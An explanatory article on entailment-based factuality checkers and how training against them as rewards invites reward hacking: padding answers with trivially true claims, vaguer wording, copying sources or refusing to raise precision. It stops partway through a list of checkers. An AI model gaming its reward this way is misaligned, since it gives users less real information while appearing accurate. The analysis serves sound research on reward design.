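# How entailment-based factuality rewards get gamed by trivially true content

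## How a factuality check becomes a training reward

An entailment-based factuality reward is a score that an automatic checker gives to a language model's text. The score is high when a body of evidence supports what the text states, and low when it does not. Training then adjusts the model so that its later texts score higher. Developers use such rewards because language models write fluent falsehoods and human checking is too expensive to use during training. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), having people check one model-written biography cost about four dollars. *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small training run that produces 16 responses to each of 24 prompts at each of 100 steps, or 38,400 responses to score.

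Automatic checkers can handle that volume, but a model can raise its score without giving the reader any more correct information. It can copy its source, leave out the difficult details, state what nobody would dispute, or decline to answer. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. How a model can do this depends on what the check computes and how training uses the result.

### Entailment, faithfulness and truth

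A premise entails a hypothesis when the premise, if true, makes the hypothesis true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of texts by this relation into entailed, neutral and contradicted. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents 570,152 such pairs, collected mostly by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asking for three new captions. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", which entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

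Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof. Bowman and colleagues told the workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, so a classifier trained on these pairs learns what people take to follow from a text. When further annotators labeled about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of five chose the same label for 98% of them, but all five agreed on only 58%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral pairs.

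A text is faithful to a source when the source supports everything in it, and true when it matches the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary detail that is true but unfaithful. A news article about the contest for mayor of London never mentions the year, and a model's summary places the election in 2016. The year is correct, but nothing in the article supports it. The paper calls this kind of addition an extrinsic hallucination, and calls a distortion of what the source does contain an intrinsic hallucination.

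Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) translate these terms into NLI labels in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. They label intrinsic errors as contradictions of the source and extrinsic errors as neutral to it. Their example is an article about an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. They treat a summary that moves the quake to central Italy as a contradiction and one that adds seven deaths as neutral. However, the article also states that there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a stricter reader might well call the added deaths a contradiction.

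A checker that penalizes everything the source does not support will penalize some true statements. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from 2020 summarizers were false, so this hardly mattered at the time. But the models with the most pretraining already added true background more often than the others, so the figure is probably a poor guide to current models.

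Checking claims against an encyclopedia or a search engine instead of a single document gives a better measure of truth, but the result is only as reliable as the evidence. Min and colleagues therefore define support relative to a chosen knowledge source. In one error they examined, Wikipedia's prose credited Sajid Nadiadwala with "various" awards for a directing debut, while its own table listed one.

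### Scoring a summary with an entailment classifier

An invented news item and an invented summary of it will show how the main kinds of check differ. The news item:

> The Harwick footbridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracked cables. The council expects repairs to take six weeks. About 900 people cross the bridge each day. A free ferry will run until the bridge reopens.

The summary:

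> The Harwick footbridge has closed because of cracked cables. Repairs will take six months. The bridge opened in 1931.

The news item entails the summary's first sentence and contradicts the sentence about repairs. It doesn't include the bridge's opening date. Suppose 1931 is correct and a local history page gives the date.

The simplest check gives an NLI classifier the whole source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. The classifier outputs a probability for each of the three labels, and the probability of "entailed" becomes the score. The Harwick summary should score close to zero, because a text with one unsupported sentence is not entailed as a whole.

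In practice the score can be far off. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a competitive classifier gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed, even though the document doesn't support the last sentence. Laban and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in length, since NLI classifiers learn mostly from single sentences (the premises that Bowman and colleagues collected average 14 tokens, or word pieces), while a news article can run to fifty sentences or more.

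Their remedy is to run the classifier on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. For each summary sentence they keep the highest entailment score, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best, and they average these to score the summary. In their example the three best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The Harwick texts make twelve pairs. If the best scores were 0.97, 0.02 and 0.03, the summary would get 0.34.

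Besides repairing the classifier, the change alters what the score measures. A whole-text score judges whether the source supports the entire summary, while the averaged score is roughly the share of summary sentences that have support. The averaged score also requires each summary sentence to follow from a single source sentence, which penalizes a summary that combines facts from two source sentences into one.

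### Scoring a summary with questions

Another family of checks uses two models, one that writes questions and one that answers them. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) built one such metric, QAGS, in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as candidate answers. The first model writes a hundred candidate questions to fit them, and after filtering, the twenty most probable remain. The second model answers each question once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average word overlap between the two answers, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical answers.

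For the Harwick summary, with four questions instead of twenty, the calculation would look like this:

| Question written from the summary | Answer from the summary | Answer from the news item | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has closed? | the Harwick footbridge | the Harwick footbridge | 1 |
| What caused the closure? | cracked cables | cracked cables | 1 |
| How long will repairs take? | six months | six weeks | 0.5 |
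| When did the bridge open? | 1931 | no answer | 0 |

The average is 0.625. The false repair time gets half credit because both answers contain the word "six". Exact matching would give it zero, but when Wang and colleagues tried that method on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its correlation with human judgments was lower, 0.46 against 0.55. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) shortens the procedure. It generates each question and its answer from the summary, answers the question from the document only, and counts a mismatch as a sign of unfaithful content.

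Because all of these questions come from the summary, omissions can't lower the score. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds questions written from the source and checks whether the summary contains the answers. The questions from the summary give a precision score, much as in QAGS, and the questions from the source give a recall score. The Harwick news item might yield five questions: what closed, what the engineers found, how long repairs will take, how many people cross each day, and what will run in the meantime. The summary contains answers to three of them, so if the questions are weighted equally, its recall is 0.6, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall is about 0.61.

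The recall score checks only whether the summary contains an answer to a question, correct or not, so the false "six months" earns full credit. Scialom and colleagues chose this approach because comparing answers by word overlap would mark a correct answer wrong if it used different words, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics". They also tried weighting the questions with a classifier trained on which questions human-written summaries tend to answer. The classifier can give the question about repair time more weight than the one about the number of pedestrians.

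The two directions measure different things. On a large set of human ratings, the precision half of QuestEval correlated at 0.47 with consistency and 0.22 with relevance, while the recall half correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Writing questions from a source doesn't work when a person asks a chatbot for a biography without supplying one, and the answer may contain dozens of facts. Claim decomposition handles this case. A language model splits the text into short claims, a retriever or search engine fetches evidence for each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. That last step is again an entailment judgment, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis, except that neutral and contradicted usually merge into a single label, unsupported.

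Min and colleagues built the FActScore metric for biographies and Wikipedia. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They considered whole sentences too coarse because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In the automatic version, InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model) splits the text into atomic facts. A retriever then finds Wikipedia passages, and an evaluating model receives the passages, the atomic fact and the question "True or False?". The label is the word to which the model assigns the higher probability. Every atomic fact has the same weight, and responses that decline to answer are excluded from the average.

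SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, applies the method to other subjects and uses Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes its steps. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, so its claims are also atomic facts. It then rewrites each claim to replace pronouns and vague references, because a search for "the bridge opened in 1931" would return results about many bridges. Finally, it removes claims that are irrelevant to the question and sends the rest to the search engine.

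VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own checker, extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes one event or state along with the details of time and place that identify it. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, where an atomic splitter might make three. It extracts no claims from advice, fiction or opinion. The extracting model receives the user's question and the neighboring sentences, so the claims need no rewriting afterwards, and there is no separate step for relevance. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query. The claim passes if the results, at most ten, support every part of it and contradict none.

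A claim that fails the check is unsupported, but not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%.

For the Harwick summary, suppose the evidence includes both the news item and the local history page. A splitter in the style of FActScore or SAFE would produce four claims: the bridge has closed, cracked cables are the reason, repairs will take six months, and the bridge opened in 1931. Three are supported, which gives a score of 0.75. VeriScore would probably keep the opening sentence whole and produce three claims, two of them supported, which gives 0.67. The text and evidence are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the text is split. The 1931 date failed both the entailment check and the question check, but it passes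 here because the evidence also includes the history page.

This process is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical response of 14 sentences contains 23 claims, and VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, or about 100 seconds, to score it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds by running these calls in parallel, which let them use the check during training.

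### Factual precision, detail level and F1@K

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out the standard quantities compactly. Let $T$ be the number of claims in a response and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with $F_1@K = 0$ when $S = 0$. $P$ is factual precision. $S$ on its own is the detail level. $R_K$ is recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two.

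With $K = 20$, a response with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision, recall and F1@20 of 0.75. A response with 5 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1@20 of 0.40. Precision alone ranks the short response higher, while F1@20 ranks the long one higher.

The formula does not specify $K$. Song and colleagues set it, for each domain, to the median number of claims across all the models' responses. SAFE's benchmark bases it on the lengths that people prefer, and Amatya and colleagues use 20 and 19 for their two sets of prompts. The choice greatly affects the scores. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo on SAFE's benchmark at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$.

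The term "recall" also fits $R_K$ only loosely, because $R_K$ counts any supported claims, up to $K$. Recall in QuestEval, by contrast, depends on what the source contains.

### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. At each training step, the policy generates responses, the checker scores them, and an update to $\theta$ makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Any of the checks above can supply the score. For instance, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability that an NLI classifier assigns to "entailed".

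Nearly all such training includes a brake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that the frozen copy would rarely produce, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

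With unlimited capacity and perfect optimization, the solution is the starting model's distribution with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model but differ by 0.25 in factual precision, the more precise one ends up about twelve times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and less than twice as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the starting model could have produced. The penalty does not depend on whether a response is useful, so an uninformative answer that was already likely under the starting model incurs almost no penalty.

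Most recent systems compute the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. GRPO doesn't need the second network that older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train to predict the reward.

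Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the loop. Developers generate responses once, score them, and store pairs in which $y_c$, the chosen response, has a higher score than $y_r$, the rejected one. Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right),$$

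where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen response, relative to the starting model, above the rejected one. Only the order of the two scores enters. A pair with precisions of 0.9 and 0.2 counts the same as a pair with 0.61 and 0.60, unless the developer filters the pairs beforehand.

Several of these systems rank responses by factual precision. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) prefers the response whose claims have the higher average truthfulness, estimated from reference texts or from the model's own confidence, so it needs no human labels. *FLAME* (2024) generates ten biographies per person, compares all 45 pairs by FActScore, and discards ties. Chen and colleagues also built a DPO baseline with stricter rules. From ten responses, they take the pair with the widest gap in precision and require that gap to exceed 0.1. The two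 lengths must also be within about 10% of each other, because the more factual response tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief.

In 2025 and 2026, developers used every kind of check described here except question answering in training. Among the preference methods, *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels individual sentences, so the model learns only from the correct sentences in the chosen response and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several consistency metrics to build its preference pairs.

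Some systems score newly generated responses during training. The reward used by Chen and colleagues combines VeriScore's counts with a language model's judgment of whether the answer is better than a reference answer. Fan and colleagues list several other systems. FSPO applies an NLI classifier to each sentence of the model's reasoning, KnowRL checks atomic facts against a knowledge base, RLFH uses a language model to judge individual statements, and FaithRL uses a model trained to score intermediate steps. Their own system, CorVer, doesn't check entailment. It looks up how often the subject and object of a sentence occur near each other in Wikipedia.

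## Why true but empty text earns a high reward

An entailment check measures whether evidence supports a text, not how much the text tells a reader. Each detail in an answer can fail the check, but none earns extra credit for being specific or hard to know. This creates an incentive to write safe, empty text even when the checker makes no mistakes.

### Weaker claims are safer

Suppose claim A entails claim B. Any evidence that supports A also supports B, because whatever follows from A follows from the evidence too. B can also be true when A is false. In terms of probability,

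$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \;\ge\; P(A).$$

Replacing a claim with a weaker one that follows from it never lowers the chance of passing a sound check, and usually raises it.

Suppose someone asks a model when Edith Marlow, the fictional designer of the Harwick footbridge, was born. The model's best guess is a specific date, but it may be wrong. In the table below, each claim entails the one beneath it, and the probabilities are invented. The last column gives the information, in bits, that each claim would carry for a reader who already knows which century she was born in. A claim that picks out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits.

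| Claim | Chance of being correct | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow was born on 14 March 1893 | 0.40 | 15.2 bits |
| Marlow was born in March 1893 | 0.50 | 10.2 bits |
| Marlow was born in 1893 | 0.70 | 6.6 bits |
| Marlow was born in the 1890s | 0.92 | 3.3 bits |
| Marlow was born in the nineteenth century | 0.99 | 0 bits |

A reward for passing the check favors the last claim, which gives this reader no new information. Multiplying the two columns would reverse the ranking, from 6.1 bits for the exact day down to zero for the century. But that product would encourage guessing, because it includes no penalty for misleading the reader.

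Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) formalize the argument in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They call an output correct when a reference text entails it. Making an output less specific enlarges the set of possible references that entail it, and every reference entails an output that makes no claim at all.

One method splits a GPT-4 answer into claims and removes the least certain ones until the answer reaches a user-chosen probability of being entirely correct. On biographies, that probability rose from 30% to 80%, and the answers kept most of their claims. A reward for support sets no such target, so a policy gains from further cuts as long as any doubtful claim remains.

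A model can also keep every claim but make it vaguer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. It turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a claim about the year 1994 and, at a higher confidence level, into a claim that his birthday was not typical or common. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged because there was little doubt about it. All four rewriters they compared raised the FActScore of biographies, including an ordinary Llama model that they had only prompted to be less specific.

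For their tests on short questions, Jiang and colleagues had to change the grading instructions so that the grader would not reject answers for being less specific than the reference. If a grader requires as much detail as the reference, a model can't earn reward by making its answer less specific. A claim-by-claim entailment check allows this because it tests each claim only at the level of detail the answer gives.

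Philosophers recognized this problem long before language models. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argued that a statement has more content the more ways it could turn out false, so its content grows as its probability falls. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" entails "All orbits of planets are ellipses", has more content, and is easier to refute. Popper warned that a hypothesis "may be very probable simply because it tells us nothing ...". Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, defined one measure of a statement's content as one minus its probability before any evidence. By this measure, a tautology such as "it is raining or it is not" has zero content, while a contradiction has the maximum and is "too informative to be true". Content alone would therefore also make a poor reward. Popper wanted theories with high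 content that had also survived serious tests, and proposed a measure of confirmation that gives a tautology zero even though its probability is one.

### Precision ignores what an answer leaves out

Factual precision counts only the claims that an answer makes, so omitting facts cannot lower it. Min and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced FActScore that a model may score higher if it often declines to answer or writes fewer facts. The metric also weights all claims equally, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among its basic assumptions, so "Marlow was a person" counts as much as her date of birth.

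Suppose a model writes a biography of Marlow with 20 claims, of which 14 are supported. It could instead write only three obvious claims, or keep the biography and add 20 obvious claims. The table gives the precision and F1@20 of each answer.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 14 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Three obvious claims | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
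| Original plus 20 obvious claims | 34 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The padded biography contains the same six errors as the original. Adding 100 obvious claims instead of 20 would raise its precision to 0.95 without correcting any of them. If the checker counts repeats, the added claims can even be identical. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times can earn perfect precision.

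F1@20 penalizes the three-claim answer but increases the reward for padding, because obvious claims raise both precision and recall. A count of supported claims measures detail only if the claims are worth including. *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark built on factual precision, leaves out recall partly because an answer with more claims may still lack relevance or usefulness.

The same arithmetic determines which uncertain claims a model should include. Let an answer have $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and consider adding one more whose chance of being supported is $p$. The expected precision rises only if

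$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{S}{T}.$$

When the reward is precision, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than the answer's current average. If an answer is at 0.95, adding a claim that is 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score, although most readers would probably want that claim. Dropping a claim that is less certain than the average raises the score, and the next weakest claim can then be dropped for the same reason. If the policy keeps doing this, it ends up with only the claims it is most certain of. An answer with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so the developer must choose a reward for refusals, and that choice determines when refusing earns more than answering.

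### Whole-text checks penalize length

A whole-text check should accept a summary only if every claim in it is supported. Suppose each claim independently has a 0.95 chance of being supported. A summary with three claims then passes with probability $0.95^3 = 0.86$, while one with twenty passes with probability $0.95^{20} = 0.36$, even though both have an expected precision of 0.95. For the longer summary to pass as often as the shorter one, each of its claims would need about a 0.992 chance of being supported.

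Errors in real text tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people may get five facts wrong at once, so a long text is entirely correct more often than multiplying the probabilities of its individual claims would suggest. But adding a claim never raises the chance that every claim passes. A text entails each of its own parts, so deleting a sentence is another way to weaken the text.

Obvious claims offset errors elsewhere in the text when the score is precision. They have no effect on a sound whole-text check, because multiplying by a probability of one changes nothing, and a single false claim still makes the whole text fail. A policy trained on precision can therefore gain by adding safe sentences, while one trained on a whole-text check gains mainly by removing risky ones. Obvious claims also offset errors in an average over sentences, like the one Laban and colleagues use.

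When the policy has a source document, the surest way to get a high entailment score is to copy from it. A text entails every sentence it contains, so a sentence copied word for word from the Harwick news item always passes a sound entailment check. Unlike a vague sentence, a copied one can be full of detail. But summarizing means choosing what matters and stating it more briefly, and the entailment score measures neither. Adding a recall score doesn't solve this by itself, because a copy of the entire news item is fully supported and also contains the answer to every question one could write from it. Only a length limit or a separate measure of copying would penalize that copy.

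### What optimization adds

Precision can work reasonably well as a measurement when the models being compared write answers of similar length and detail. Training removes that condition, because the policy can change the length and detail of its answers to raise the score.

The KL-penalized objective makes it possible to calculate how far an ideal policy would go. That policy, as noted earlier, is the starting policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Written out for one prompt $x$, it is

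$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective shows why it is the best choice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calls the same solution the "tilted distribution", but there $\beta$ multiplies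 the reward, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.

For two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels and only the difference in reward matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi^*(a)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\; e^{(r(b)-r(a))/\beta}.$$

Let $a$ be the 20-claim biography, with a precision of 0.70, and $b$ the empty answer, which makes three obvious claims and has a precision of 1.00. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the empty answer by $e^3$, or about 20. If the starting policy wrote the biography 95% of the time and the empty answer 5% of the time, the ideal trained policy writes the empty answer 51% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.85, which looks like progress on a training chart, but neither answer has become more accurate. The average number of supported claims falls from 13.5 to 8.3.

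Actual training only approximates this ideal, because it runs for a limited number of steps and can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. But with 16 responses per prompt, as in the run Fan and colleagues describe, an answer with a 5% chance appears at least once in 56% of the groups. Its reward is then above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely.

The reward's scale matters as much as $\beta$. Roit and colleagues weight their reward, the log-probability of entailment, by $1-\alpha$ and the KL term by $\alpha$. The ideal policy therefore multiplies each summary's starting probability by its entailment probability raised to the power $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. They tested $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which give powers of nine and four. If the classifier's probabilities for the three-claim and twenty-claim texts above equal the true chances of 0.86 and 0.36, the odds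 shift towards the shorter text by a factor of about 2,600 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 33 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Real summaries in their experiments are far more alike than these two texts, so the actual shift would be much smaller. Roit and colleagues warn that a reward based only on entailment risks producing copied or less informative summaries.

Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, all the probability goes to the texts that tie for the highest reward. Many texts tie when the reward is precision. A biography with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 1.00, and so does "Marlow was a person." With the penalty, two tied answers keep the same odds relative to each other that they had under the starting policy.

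So empty text scores higher on precision than detailed text only when the detailed text is partly wrong. The pressure toward empty text should then be weakest on subjects the model knows well and strongest on obscure ones, where a detailed answer is likely to contain errors. Leaving out some detail is reasonable there, since a model that doesn't know a date should not invent one. But Marlow's biography had 14 correct claims alongside its six errors, and the reward is the same whether the model removes only the errors or all the detail.

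### A faulty checker and a wrong target

A bad text can get a high reward for two reasons. The checker may make a mistake, like the classifier in Laban and colleagues' example that gave a high score to a partly unsupported summary. Or the checker may label every claim correctly, including claims like "Joe Biden is a human," which Wikipedia supports, but the reward computed from those labels measures the wrong thing.

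To find out whether the checker or the reward's target is at fault, a developer can give the same claims and evidence to careful human annotators and recompute the reward from their labels. If a suspicious text no longer scores high, the checker was at fault. If it still does, the target is wrong, and a more accurate checker won't help.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a less obvious case, in which a paragraph about Dick Hanley mixes facts about two people of that name, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would wrongly think the facts all describe one man. Annotators could reasonably agree with the checker if they saw the claims one at a time, but they should reject the paragraph if they read all of it. Fixing this requires checking which person each claim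 is about, rather than judging the isolated claims more accurately.

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from training a policy to match it. A faulty checker or a badly chosen reward makes the target wrong, and longer training or a better algorithm then only brings the policy closer to that target.

Improving the checker can even make it less likely to reject empty text. An imperfect checker might accept "Marlow was born in March 1893" but reject "Marlow was born in the nineteenth century", because the source never mentions a century. Such mistakes make vague claims somewhat risky. A perfect checker would accept the vague claim whenever it accepted the precise one, because the precise claim entails it. The incentive to be vague goes away only when the reward also depends on how useful the claims are to the reader.

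## Testing a checker before training on it

Without training anything, a developer can find many of a checker's weaknesses by writing a few texts whose correct ranking is obvious, scoring them, and seeing where the scores disagree with that ranking. Researchers have tested entailment models in similar ways since about 2018. Several of the flaws they found raise the scores of vague or copied text, which a factuality reward encourages even when the checker is perfect.

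### Vague wording and copied wording

An entailment model should compare the hypothesis with the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the caption pairs from Bowman and colleagues, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The wording of the hypothesis was often enough to predict the label, because crowdworkers tended to write entailed sentences by making the caption vaguer. For a caption in which a woman talks to two men, one worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The workers' instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs into "animals". As a result, short hypotheses and words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" became signs of entailment.

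A classifier trained on such pairs can learn to score a sentence higher because it is vague. Three leading models of the time correctly labeled 92% to 93% of the pairs that the premise-blind classifier also got right, but only 69% to 73% of the rest. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that physicians also wrote vaguely when they wrote entailed sentences from clinical notes, using words that express probability and generic versions of specific terms. A classifier trained on those sentences could learn to favor hedged claims too.

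Models can also use shared words as a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailed whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In the training data of MultiNLI, a widely used collection of pairs, they counted 2,158 cases that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 simple pairs in which the rule fails half the time. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge." All four models they tested nearly always answered "entailed". On pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, and BERT, the strongest, failed on every pair with a swapped subject and object. Adding similar pairs to the training data reduced the problem.

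Metrics built for summaries had a related weakness. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary takes word for word from the article. Two trained faithfulness metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with density (0.59 and 0.76) than with human ratings (0.36 and 0.38). Density alone picked the more faithful of two summarization systems 81% of the time, about as often as either metric. Among systems that were faithful and also used their own words, density and both metrics were right only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. Training on such a metric would reward a model for copying even when it could be faithful in its own words.

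Newer checkers still have this bias. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents. In summaries and long answers that copied heavily from the source, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also rejected supported claims more often when their wording differed from the source.

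Overall accuracy can hide such problems. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The largest MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse rates, with the same average. Training against these two checkers would produce different models, because a lenient checker rewards unsupported claims and a strict one withholds reward from correct claims in unfamiliar wording.

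### Planted errors

Another way to test a metric is to damage good summaries on purpose. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) set out five conditions for a factuality metric. Its score should lie between the scores of an unrelated summary and a human-written one. It should fall as errors accumulate, for every type of error and every kind of text, and agree with human ratings. They also expect a score near zero for an empty summary and near one for a copy of the whole source, although a training reward should not give full marks to a copy.

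Researchers planted one to three errors in each summary. ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, rose from 10.6 to 10.9 on one-sentence news summaries as they added errors that did not involve names. The question-based metric FEQA fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three errors in names, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds. On summaries written by a model, FEQA's scores were almost unrelated to the number of errors. A metric that fails on planted errors is unsuitable, but one that passes still needs to be compared with human labels on real output.

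FEQA has this weakness because question-based metrics generate questions only about names and noun phrases. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that about a quarter of the wrong words in their test summaries lay outside such phrases. The metrics also drop a question when the answering model can't recover the intended answer from the summary, which leaves that phrase unchecked.

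An error in one part of a summary can also make a correct part look wrong, because the metric builds its questions from the summary. In one example, a summary reports that someone has collected matchbox labels for 15 years, but the article never mentions 15 years. The metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", finds no answer in the article, and marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as an error. A baseline that looked up each word in the article located errors better than QuestEval and a newer metric, QAFactEval. Having people write the questions did not solve the problem. These metrics can judge a whole summary reasonably well, but they don't locate errors reliably enough to be used to reward or penalize individual phrases.

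Chen, Liu and Qiu took the approach further in 2021 with AdvFact, a set of 24 test sets made by targeted edits, which they used to test six leading checkers (described in Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, *Can We Trust the Judges?*, 2026).

### Edits that add nothing

A reward also needs to stay put when a text has not improved. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested for this as well as for sensitivity to errors, and revised their study in November 2025. They examined six checkers:

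- QuestEval, the question-based metric
- SummaC-Conv, a version of SummaC that combines sentence scores with a small trained layer
- UniEval, which puts yes-or-no questions about the summary to a language model
- AlignScore, a classifier trained on several related tasks
- MiniCheck
- GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score a summary's consistency with its source

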